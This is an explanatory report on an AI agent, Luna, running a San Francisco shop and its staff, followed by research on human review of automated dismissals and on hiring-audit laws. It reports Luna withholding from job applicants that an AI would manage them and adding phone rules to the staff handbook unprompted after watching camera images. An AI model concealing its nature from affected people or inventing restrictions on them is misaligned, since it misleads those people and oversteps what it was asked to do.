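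Another weakness was that Andon Market gave only its AI agent, Luna, the authority to take payments. The Next Web describes how two members of a psychiatry department at a Boston hospital came to buy two mugs in June while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorised them to. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, receiving contradictory instructions and payment links that failed. The mugs arrived broken. In an ordinary shop, the person at the till could have taken the money while the manager was out.

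The losses are poor evidence that an AI agent runs a shop worse than a person would. Andon Labs has no human-managed boutique with the same rent for comparison, many new shops lose money in their first months, and the founders never expected a profit. The records do show that neither agent could yet be trusted with a budget without people to notice its mistakes. The fixed budgets also limited how much those mistakes could cost.

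### Hiring, rotas and leave

Luna advertised jobs on the website Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who were curious about the project but had no retail experience. It did not always mention that it was an AI unless the applicant asked. It said that disclosing this in the advertisement would confuse candidates and "likely deter good applicants".

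Without being told to hide anything, Luna didn't tell applicants that an AI would manage them. That fact made the job harder to fill, but applicants had an obvious interest in knowing it. By contrast, the journalist Evan Ratliff, who also had AI agents supervise a human employee, told Scientific American that everyone who applied knew about the arrangement beforehand.

The agents were very accommodating to their staff. Across both businesses, Luna and Mona approved all 26 requests for leave and issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals, according to Andon Labs figures given by TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, in its summary of a report by the news site The Decoder. Luna answered messages about lateness with "no worries", gave people days off even when the shop had to close as a result, and offered to lend an employee money.

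An agent that agrees to everything can also break the law. Luna approved a rota with work on seven days a week, which can oblige a Californian employer to pay a higher rate. Andon Labs, as the employer, would have owed that money. Luna also lost the staff rota the day after the shop's grand opening and had to email every employee to ask if someone could come in. The café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, according to Fortune (2026), but this does not show how much of the credit belongs to Mona and how much to the people behind it.

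Luna also negotiates pay, and Success holds it responsible for a pay gap, though not a malicious one. An agent that gives people what they ask for might well create such a gap without intending to discriminate, by paying more to those who ask for more.

Luna can look at still images from a security camera. When it saw an employee using a phone during a slow hour, it added tighter phone rules to the staff handbook. Claw Times, citing NBC News, quotes Petersson as saying, "We saw that, and thought, wow, it feels dystopian." Luna's record on lateness suggests that it was much less likely to enforce a rule than to write one.

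The staff disagree about what it is like to work there. A part-time employee who had worked at the shop since it opened told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". He worried more about the shop's failure to make money. Felix Carson, another worker quoted in TIME's report, found the arrangement nauseating and said he was there because he needed a job. He thought the AI industry shouldn't do whatever it likes just because it has the money. Both men were still employed by Andon Labs when they spoke, and neither was the person who had been dismissed.

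### The dismissal, step by step

Six days before the worker started, Luna wrote a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a written warning, and further ones could lead to dismissal. The worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, once opening the shop 68 minutes late when nobody else was on duty. Luna recorded six of the late arrivals and said nothing about the other 11. According to TechFeed, the worker had also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

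At that rate, the third late arrival would have come at around the fourth shift. Even the six that Luna recorded were enough to meet the handbook's threshold if three of them fell within 30 days. Luna had the rule and the data but did not apply one to the other. A simple spreadsheet formula would have done so, which is a good argument for combining an AI agent with fixed rules.

Eventually a member of Andon Labs' staff asked Luna to search its memory for its own guidelines and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna found the rule but proposed only a warning. The staff member then pointed out that the worker had already had several formal discussions and a written warning. Luna went through the whole record and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the card purchases, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. It offered a final written warning with a two-week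 improvement plan as an alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and chose dismissal. They told the worker themselves because Luna had advised that a person should have that conversation.

The published accounts conflict on whether Luna had previously warned the worker. The Next Web reports that it had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training over several months. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule*, writes that it issued none. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports only that Andon Labs' staff told Luna about earlier warnings. These accounts could be compatible if the warnings concerned something other than lateness, or if people at Andon Labs had given them. Under the handbook, dismissal was the next step only if the worker had already received a written warning for lateness. Otherwise the next step was a warning, and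 Luna's first proposal was better than its second.

Reports also disagree about which model made the decision. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, as SFist (2026) did when the shop opened in April, while TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have upgraded Luna between the opening and the decision. A photograph that KQED published in December shows a screen in the shop displaying the name Claude Fable 5.2, so Andon Labs has certainly upgraded Luna since the decision.

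By Aghion and Tirole's definition, people held most of the real authority in this dismissal. They chose when to raise the question, supplied the fact that changed Luna's answer, and could have picked the improvement plan. The reverse happens when an overloaded supervisor signs whatever the system proposes. In its post on the dismissal, which Goryachev quotes, Andon Labs openly describes a single event in which "we had to remind her to act".

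The Decoder's report, as TechFeed summarises it, attributes the delay to a common weakness of current AI agents, which follow direct instructions well but struggle to retain knowledge over long periods and to act without a prompt. Ratliff noticed the same thing in his own experiment, where his agents would ask the employee to do something and then forget they had asked, so they could not check whether she had done it properly. This makes it less likely that Luna's passivity was specific to one company's software.

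### The same decisions on seven models

Andon Labs replayed the dismissal on seven other models, three times each, to see whether they would have acted differently. Four models recommended dismissal in all three runs. More capable models did so more consistently, with the exception of GPT-5.6 Terra, which never recommended it. Andon Labs also tested OpenAI's older GPT-4o after someone on social media predicted that it would not fire the worker. It chose dismissal in 20% of runs, which may be explained by its reputation for agreeing with users too readily.

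Three runs per model is a small sample. A model that recommends dismissal 37% of the time has a 5% chance of doing so three times in a row. One that recommends it 20% of the time, like GPT-4o, will decline to recommend it three times in a row about half the time, so the results cannot distinguish GPT-5.6 Terra from GPT-4o. The pattern across models is more persuasive than any single model's result, but it comes from only one personnel file.

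The replays also tested for only one kind of mistake, failing to recommend a warranted dismissal. This worker had broken a clear rule many times, so a model might have recommended dismissal because it was harsh or because it applied the handbook competently. To distinguish the two, Andon Labs would need a second file in which the worker should keep the job, for instance because the late arrivals followed a bus timetable change that the manager had agreed to accommodate. A model that recommended dismissal only in the first case would be showing judgement. Because the replays include no blameless workers, they can't measure how often models wrongly recommend dismissal.

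Andon Labs also replayed the search for a replacement. The applicant's file contained several warning signs, including frequent changes of job. All seven models recommended hiring the applicant in all three of their runs, and treated the job changes as a sign of broad experience. When Andon Labs then reminded the models of the problems with the dismissed worker, in 18 of the 21 runs they recommended checking references before hiring anyone.

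In the real case, Luna could not reach any of the references the applicant had named. It arranged a paid trial shift anyway, then again recommended hiring the applicant, as the models did in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs eventually required at least one reference before hiring. No reference could be obtained, so the applicant did not get the job.

The models requested references for sound reasons, but mostly went ahead with the hire when the check produced nothing. An owner who looked only at the procedure would see a sensible precaution, even though it didn't affect the decision. The numbers are easy to overrate, because running one file 21 times is closer to one observation than to 21. No human managers saw the same file, and a manager with a shift to fill might have taken the same risk. The applicant was never actually hired, so it is unknown whether the hire would have turned out badly.

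### Whether a lenient AI boss is reassuring

*Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presents the dismissal as an early glimpse of what it could be like to have an AI boss. Luna, the AI manager, was mostly inattentive rather than ruthless, as people often fear AI managers will be. Petersson himself said that "a human boss would probably fire them much sooner". On this evidence, AI agents of mid-2026 did not look for reasons to punish people, and Luna's case does not support claims that they already do.

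Luna was lenient because it had lost track of its rule, whereas the mercy that defenders of human managers have in mind is a decision to make an exception. For most of 17 late arrivals, the worker heard "no worries" or nothing at all, and could reasonably have concluded that nobody minded. The worker then lost the job partly because of the lateness. A stricter manager who warned the worker in the first fortnight would have left them a chance to change. The other employees were no better off, since somebody has to cover when a colleague does not turn up.

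A tendency to go along with whoever spoke to it last may also explain both Luna's leniency and its decision to dismiss. It said yes to employees who wanted time off, proposed a warning when left to itself, and changed that to dismissal after one remark from its operator. If so, the employees benefit only as long as the owner stays silent. An owner who wanted to get rid of a union organiser could search for a few late arrivals, ask the agent whether that person was still a good fit, and probably get a well-written case for dismissal. The compliance that Köbis and colleagues found in older models is consistent with this.

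On a more favourable reading, the agent changed its proposal because the operator's remark contained new information. A good manager should change her mind on learning that a worker has already had a written warning. Andon Labs could test the two explanations by having a person push for dismissal without offering new facts, or cite warnings that are not in the records. An agent with sound judgement would keep to its first proposal, or at least ask to see the warnings.

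An owner could also easily make the agent less passive by having software prompt it every Monday to compare the timesheets with the handbook. Goryachev recommends regular checks of roughly this kind. An agent that had overlooked 11 late arrivals would then find all of them, in every branch of a chain, but would understand no better why people were late. Workers therefore cannot rely for long on an AI manager failing to notice violations.

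Newer models may not need the prompt. If more capable models do choose dismissal more consistently, Luna's successors will be stricter in cases like this one. Petersson warned in TIME's report that developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless in pursuing goals, and that giving such models the power to fire people may lead to a future people would not want to live in. The replays cannot confirm this, because firing a worker who is late for three-quarters of their shifts is not ruthless. A model that dismissed blameless people when doing so raised profits would be evidence for his warning.

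At Andon Market, staff have guaranteed pay, the founders do not expect a profit, and Luna has never had to choose between an employee's job and the shop's survival. Andon Labs does not expect these protections to last as it continues its experiments. In its launch post, quoted by Blooloop, it predicted that people "will not be able to stay in the loop" and that such guarantees would become "intractable".

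Andon Market also had far closer supervision than most businesses could afford. Y Combinator's profile lists a team of eight at Andon Labs, and Luna managed about three people at the time of the dismissal. The researchers had set out to monitor every interaction, yet they let the lateness continue for months. They may have waited on purpose to see what Luna would do, but a company with thousands of employees might not have noticed the problem. Goryachev cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 27% of 469 senior executives expected their organisations to operate mainly without human intervention by the end of 2028.

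## Whether human reviewers catch wrong decisions

Most laws and company procedures that restrict AI managers rely on a person to stop the AI's mistakes. How well this works depends on the catch rate, which is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that a reviewer changes, and the spoil rate, which is the share of its right decisions that the reviewer changes.

A reviewer's override rate alone doesn't show whether she can tell a wrong flag from a right one. In the earlier example, a system flagged 278 workers for dismissal, 98 of them wrongly. A reviewer who overturns 30% of the wrong flags saves 29 of those workers and leaves 69 to lose their jobs. If she also overturns 10% of the 180 correct flags, 18 people who deserve dismissal stay. She has then overturned 47 flags, or 17% of the total. Someone who overturned the same number at random would save only about 17 wrongly flagged workers and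 spare about 30 who deserve dismissal.

The value of her review depends on whose costs are counted. At the earlier figures, a wrongful dismissal costs the employer $5,000 and the worker $25,000, while keeping someone who deserves dismissal costs the employer $10,000. Preventing 29 wrongful dismissals saves the employer $145,000, but wrongly keeping 18 workers costs it $180,000, so an employer that considers only its own costs would drop the review. The 29 workers keep $725,000 in income, however, which makes the review clearly worthwhile overall.

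If every error counts equally, review reduces the number of errors only when

catch rate × share of decisions that are wrong > spoil rate × share that are right

About 35% of the flags are wrong, so the share of wrong flags the reviewer corrects has to be at least 1.8 times the share of right ones she overturns, or she will add more errors than she removes. The required ratio rises with the system's accuracy, to 5.7 for a system that is right 85% of the time.

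### Reviewers with biased advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. To look for it in hiring, Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five applicants to interview, with four minutes for each set. Four of the applicants were equally qualified men, two White and two from one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic). Participants favoured each group about equally often when they received no advice or balanced advice.

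Participants chose differently when the AI's advice was biased. The researchers simulated recommendations with roughly the racial bias they had measured in real models. For well-paid jobs, advice that favoured White applicants about 74% of the time led participants to favour them 75% of the time. When the researchers reversed the bias, participants' choices reversed too. When the AI recommended only one group, participants followed it about 90% of the time for well-paid jobs and about 85% for low-paid ones. Even participants who rated the advice as poor often shifted their choices towards it.

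These results come from the more attentive responses, because the researchers excluded the 15% of trials in which participants picked the fifth applicant. His experience was for a different job, and the AI never recommended him. The University of Washington (2025) suggests that hiring courses could include a test of unconscious associations, because taking one beforehand shifted choices by 13% in the experiment. That is a weak basis for a training programme, since none of the individual comparisons behind the figure was statistically significant.

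The four applicants were equally qualified, so no single choice among them was wrong. The experiment shows that reviewers pass on a system's bias, but it doesn't measure how often they would catch an unfair dismissal.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In it, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. They earned more if the person they chose did well at adding numbers or repaid more of the money. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with advice which AI they had and warned that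 relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always agreeing with it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The advice still affected who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, while those advised by the fair AI showed no preference and those advised by the discriminatory AI favoured men.

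People deferred to the software to different degrees in the two experiments, perhaps because the professionals had money at stake and saw the AI's grade for each characteristic. Reviewers did not filter out the bias in either experiment. The professionals also had a reason to accept it, because the discriminatory hiring model was more accurate than the other (91% against 85%). In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A reviewer who works for the employer may therefore allow discrimination she has noticed if it seems to serve the business.

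### When the software is better than the reviewer

A reviewer may also stop checking because the software is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a reviewer who can always find the right answer if she makes an effort. Suppose that effort cancels out a fifth of what she gains from being right. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she does best to check every case, and every decision is right. If it is right 85% of the time, she does best to accept its answers, so the better AI leads to more wrong decisions, 15% instead of none.

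Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 applications for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone, while others had an AI and knew how accurate it was.

| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
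|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% |
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72% | 75% | 74% |

Recruiters clearly spent less time when they had the better AI, but the evidence that they also made worse decisions is weak. The one-point gap in accuracy could easily be chance, and the difference was only borderline significant on a score that also counted how confident they were.

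Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same figures. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time without review, so the recruiters made its decisions considerably worse. The reported averages imply that, in every 100 applications, they corrected about eight of its 15 mistakes and changed about 18 of its 85 right answers to wrong ones. The share of mistakes they corrected was about 2.4 times the share of right answers they spoiled. With an AI this accurate, it had to be 5.7 times as large for the corrections to make up for the new errors.

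Collins considers this typical of research on statistical and human prediction. A good algorithm improves people's decisions, but the combination does worse than the algorithm alone, so he would take people out of simple prediction tasks. That conclusion fits these recruiters, who had little information about each applicant that an algorithm could not also use. It fits less well for a supervisor who can ask the picker about the heavy aisle. An employer also needs to know how accurate its system is before it removes the reviewer, and for dismissals it usually doesn't know.

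### Overrides in real organisations

Managers in real firms also seem to override good advice too often. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The test provided useful information, since people hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer in jobs that the typical worker leaves after 99 days.

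Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better colour rating on the hiring test. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions that their pool of applicants allowed. The managers who made the most exceptions had hires who left sooner, which suggests that managers did not override the test only when they knew something it had missed. At the firms that also recorded hourly output, there was no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

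The study was observational, and its data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored the test. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing managers at the same location, but they could not eliminate it. Their result also concerns managers who override often, so it doesn't mean that every override is a mistake. They suggest that a firm might limit the number of overrides instead of banning them, which would push managers to save them for the cases they feel surest about.

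Some evidence suggests that human reviewers can catch software errors. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, and staff consult the score when deciding which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites a 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and others which found that staff were able to override many of the software's errors. They may have managed this because they could also consider what callers told them.

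In hiring, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the CVs themselves produced lists that were fairer to men and women than the AI alone did, and lists tended to be fairer when recruiters deliberated more. But in Avery and colleagues' study, recruiters shortlisted fewer women than the AI did, so people do not reliably make selection fairer.

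### Green's case against oversight rules

Green treats Allegheny County as an exception. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict only fully automated decisions, others stress that officials may override the software, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that research supports none of these approaches.

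In some of his examples, people trust software too much. Police in London judged a facial-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In others, people trust it too little. American judges regularly overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. In both cases, the reviewers caught too few wrong decisions for the number of right ones they spoiled. Telling reviewers to disagree with the software more often would improve the police's decisions but make the judges' worse.

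Automation bias persists even when people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output. Explanations, another common remedy, can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong.

Green also objects that oversight rules do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and by shifting the blame from the people who chose it to the front-line staff who sign its decisions. Green would instead require a government agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human review works, and to get public approval before using the algorithm.

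A private employer can apply the same standard of evidence, though it has no electorate to ask. It could mix test files into a reviewer's ordinary work, some with known errors and some without, and count how many errors she catches and how many correct decisions she wrongly changes. Fifty planted errors would give only a rough estimate. If she caught 15, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%, but even that range would rule out the assumption that she catches nearly every error.

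Green's evidence comes mostly from courts, policing and laboratory experiments, so it is better at showing that review is generally weak than at predicting how badly a personnel department would do. This doesn't mean an employer should abolish weak review, since a reviewer who catches 30% of wrong flags still saves 29 people's jobs. Green also rejects leaving decisions to algorithms alone.

### Conditions for effective review

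A reviewer of dismissals, like a reviewer of rejected applications, needs information the system did not have. Uber had two employees review each permanent deactivation, but the driver who lost that part of his case was the one Uber had interviewed. Two reviewers who each catch 30% of wrong flags would together catch 51% if their errors were independent and either could stop a dismissal. If both read the same misleading file, the second may catch almost none of the wrong flags the first missed.

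It may also help for the supervisor to talk to the picker before seeing the recommendation. She can then ask about the aisle without already thinking of the case as one of low productivity. Green cites experiments in which people gave more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasised, often without realising it. None of the hiring experiments described here tested whether this order helps, so it is a reasonable precaution rather than an established remedy.

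Reviewers need time, but time alone does little to help them catch wrong decisions. The recruiters with the weaker AI spent 50% longer on each application but were no more accurate than the AI. They could only reread a short file. Interviewing all 278 flagged workers for two hours each would take one person about 14 working weeks, and a company with 10,000 employees can spare that much staff time. At one minute per file, the same person would finish in an afternoon but learn nothing new.

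She also needs the authority to disagree without being punished for it. Everyone can see her mistake if she reinstates a picker who then performs badly, but nobody finds out if she confirms a wrongful dismissal, because the picker is gone. A cautious reviewer will therefore confirm dismissals she doubts, even if the rules let her overturn them. An employer can correct this by judging her on a sample of both reinstatements and confirmed dismissals, and by ensuring that the AI manager has no influence over her pay or shifts. The experiments on hiring did not vary the penalty for disagreeing, so the size of this effect is unknown.

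Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study complained that they got no feedback on their own decisions or the AI's, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises that study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

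### Where to spend scarce review

No employer can give every automated decision two hours. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, offers a formula for the smallest share of a system's output that people must review to reach a given accuracy:

share to review = (target accuracy − accuracy before review) / (error rate before review × catch rate)

If the system is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the output they check, they must review 85% of it to reach a target of 80% accuracy. The formula can also show that a target is out of reach. The flags in the dismissal example are right 65% of the time. A reviewer who checks all of them and catches 30% of the errors raises that to only 75%, even if she never reverses a correct one. To reach 95%, she would have to catch 86% of the errors. Since she already checks every flag, the employer needs a better system or a better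 kind of review to reach that target.

Azevedo's formula leaves out correct decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones. Including these makes the denominator the errors reviewers catch minus the correct decisions they spoil. For Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the better AI, that difference is negative, so each extra application they reviewed lowered the expected accuracy.

In the model, successful review also has a side effect, which Azevedo calls masking. Suppose a system is right 67% of the time and reviewers correct 70% of its errors. The final decisions are then right 90% of the time, so anyone who judges the system by them will think it about 35% better than it is. An owner might then widen the system's authority or cut the review that produced the good results. To avoid this, she has to record the system's original proposals and base its authority on those.

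Azevedo's model divides work among different kinds of task, assuming that the burden of supervision rises with the square of the amount of supervised work. It assigns the most supervised work to tasks that the system gets right about 75% of the time. On tasks where the system is less accurate, too much of the output needs redoing, and where it is more accurate, reviewers rarely find an error. Azevedo has tested the model mainly in simulations. The rule for dividing work also treats all errors as equally harmful, so it suits a software team better than a personnel department.

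An employer can add the missing costs with some arithmetic. Suppose 10% of shift changes are wrong, each wrong one costs $50, and a reviewer catches half of them at two minutes per change. The reviewer then saves $1.25 a minute. Suppose also that a two-hour interview about a proposed dismissal catches 80% of wrong proposals but overturns 5% of right ones. If the employer counts workers' losses, each interview saves about $8,100, or $67 a minute. The reviewer should therefore interview everyone the system proposes to dismiss before checking any shift changes, even though shift changes are far more numerous.

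AI agents take too many small actions for people to review each one, and a harmful pattern may become visible only after many of them. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that checking each action would defeat the purpose of using an agent. They want people to set the rules beforehand, as in Holmström's delegation contract, including when the agent must hand a case to a person. People would then inspect the agent's records and revise the rules. A warehouse owner might let an agent swap shifts freely but require it to refer any change that cuts someone's weekly pay by more than a tenth or affects a worker on sick leave.

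This directs reviewers to the cases most likely to need them, but only if somebody foresaw those cases and the agent refers them. Luna overlooked its own rule on lateness, so using an ordinary program to decide which shift changes reach a person would be safer.

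## What audits, records and appeals achieve

A reviewer who sees only one file may catch a mistake in it, but she can't tell from that file alone that the software passes over women at all of a company's warehouses. She may also never hear the one fact that would clear an accused worker. Employers and governments also use audits, which look for patterns across many decisions; records, which let someone reconstruct a decision later; and appeals, which let the person affected dispute it.

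### The impact ratio and what it leaves out

New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers to use software to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the city began enforcing the law in July 2023, it became the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial hiring software.

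The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. Suppose software screens 400 women and 400 men for warehouse jobs, and passes 120 of the women and 180 of the men. The selection rates are 30% and 45%, so the ratio for women is 0.30/0.45, or 0.67. That is below 0.8, the warning level in the four-fifths guideline. To reach 0.8, the software would have needed to pass 24 more women. But Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point out that Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer has to publish the 0.67, and other laws determine whether the employer has to act on it.

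When software only scores applicants and leaves the employer to choose a cutoff, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a gap among the top scorers. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, so the ratio is 1, but the women's scores are a fifth less spread out. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and the warehouse interviews only the top tenth of applicants, it will interview about 12.5% of the men and 7.5% of the women, a ratio of 0.6. Gaps can also build up across several tools. If applicants pass through three tools in a row and the ratio for women is 0.85 at each, every tool meets the guideline, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.61.

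The ratio also does not measure accuracy, so a tool that picked candidates at random would pass. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not disability or age. A timed test that screens out people with a hand tremor could therefore produce perfect ratios every year.

The audits also do not count people who never finish applying. Suppose 500 men and 500 women start an application, 200 of the women give up when it asks for a recorded interview, and the software puts through 40% of the men and 40% of the remaining women. The published ratio is 1, but 200 men and 120 women get through. Measured from the start of the application, the ratio is 0.6.

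A low ratio does not prove discrimination either, and name-swap tests are better at isolating the effect of race or sex.

### Who publishes an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to look for audits as a job seeker would. The students spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or shops.

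The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. One warehouse could therefore be exempt because it says its recruiters give interviews equal weight, a claim outsiders can't check, while another using identical software has to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an investigator who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

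Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio of 0.67 could help applicants win a discrimination suit for much more than that. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This may be why only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, even though people in the auditing industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level.

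### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because a single audit can report dozens of ratios. All the low ratios involved race, or race and sex combined, rather than sex alone.

The audits might have been more informative with better data. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues estimate how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to one category. In the warehouse example, suppose another 100 applicants did not state their sex and all were women. If the software rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 120/500, or 24%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 220/500, or 44%. With the men's rate unchanged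 at 45%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.98. By this method, the true ratio could have been below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. Gerchick and colleagues admit that the assumption is extreme, and the figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants resemble the rest.

Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a warehouse can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors also calculate the ratios differently. Under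 the law, they are supposed to divide each group's rate by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was poorly prepared to enforce the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for that. The agency relied mainly on complaints and received just two about hiring software, according to Hoodline (2026).

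In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that helps explain the silence. Reviewers made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the auditor's independence or the data. Neither check could identify employers that had published nothing, because all 32 companies had published something.

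Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that sells these audits, give the fullest account of the city's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It saw no evidence of widespread violations, and declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to look for violations that nobody had complained about.

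A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over soon afterwards. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list their automated employment tools before the agency contacts them. In 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144, and it is unclear whether Levine's agency has since imposed a penalty under it. A bill before the council would give the agency an AI office with its own complaints portal. That would fix the misdirected calls, but applicants can't complain about software they don't know an employer used.

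### Colorado and California

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have gone much further than New York's rules by requiring employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026. On 14 May, less than two months before the act was due to take effect, the governor signed a law that repealed and replaced it.

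The new law applies from 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) explains that the law drops those three duties. Employers must instead tell people before using an automated system and give them further information if the decision goes against them. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* also lists record-keeping and human review as requirements. Colorado has in effect replaced a duty to look for patterns of discrimination with measures that help individuals dispute decisions about them. The law covers systems that "materially influence" a decision, so employers may be able to argue that it doesn't cover theirs, much as they do in New York.

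California relies more on ordinary discrimination law. Its Civil Rights Council issued rules in 2025 that, according to Diez, require employers to keep records for longer and make employers' own bias testing relevant evidence in a dispute. An employer there has a reason to test its software because the test may help its defence, whereas in New York a published audit mostly helps the other side. Human review of dismissals under SB 947 will begin in July 2027.

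### What it takes to reconstruct a decision

A record of an automated dismissal should let someone who was not involved work out why it happened. If a warehouse picker was dismissed under a fixed rule, the rule and the picker's scan times are enough. An AI agent's decision depends on much more, as Luna's dismissal recommendation at Andon Market shows.

The record needs to include the exact timesheets and messages the agent read, since it may have read only part of the file. It also needs to include the agent's standing instructions and anything people typed to it that day. Without the operator's messages, a log of Luna's decision would not show how much a person had influenced it.

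The employer should save a copy of the agent's memory at the time of the decision, because the agent keeps rewriting it. The log should show which parts of the memory the agent looked up, since an agent can overlook a rule it has stored, as Luna did. It should also record the model's settings and version; the version is still in doubt in Luna's case. The employer should keep the agent's original proposal alongside any changes people made, because otherwise nobody can tell the system's mistakes from the supervisor's.

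In 86% of New York's audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a change in the software had caused a ratio to change from one year to the next. Some companies erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared while the researchers were still checking the data they had copied from it.

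The agent's own explanation also belongs in the log, but only as another output. A language model generates its reasons the same way as the rest of its text, so they may not match what led to the recommendation, as experiments cited by Cheong and colleagues showed.

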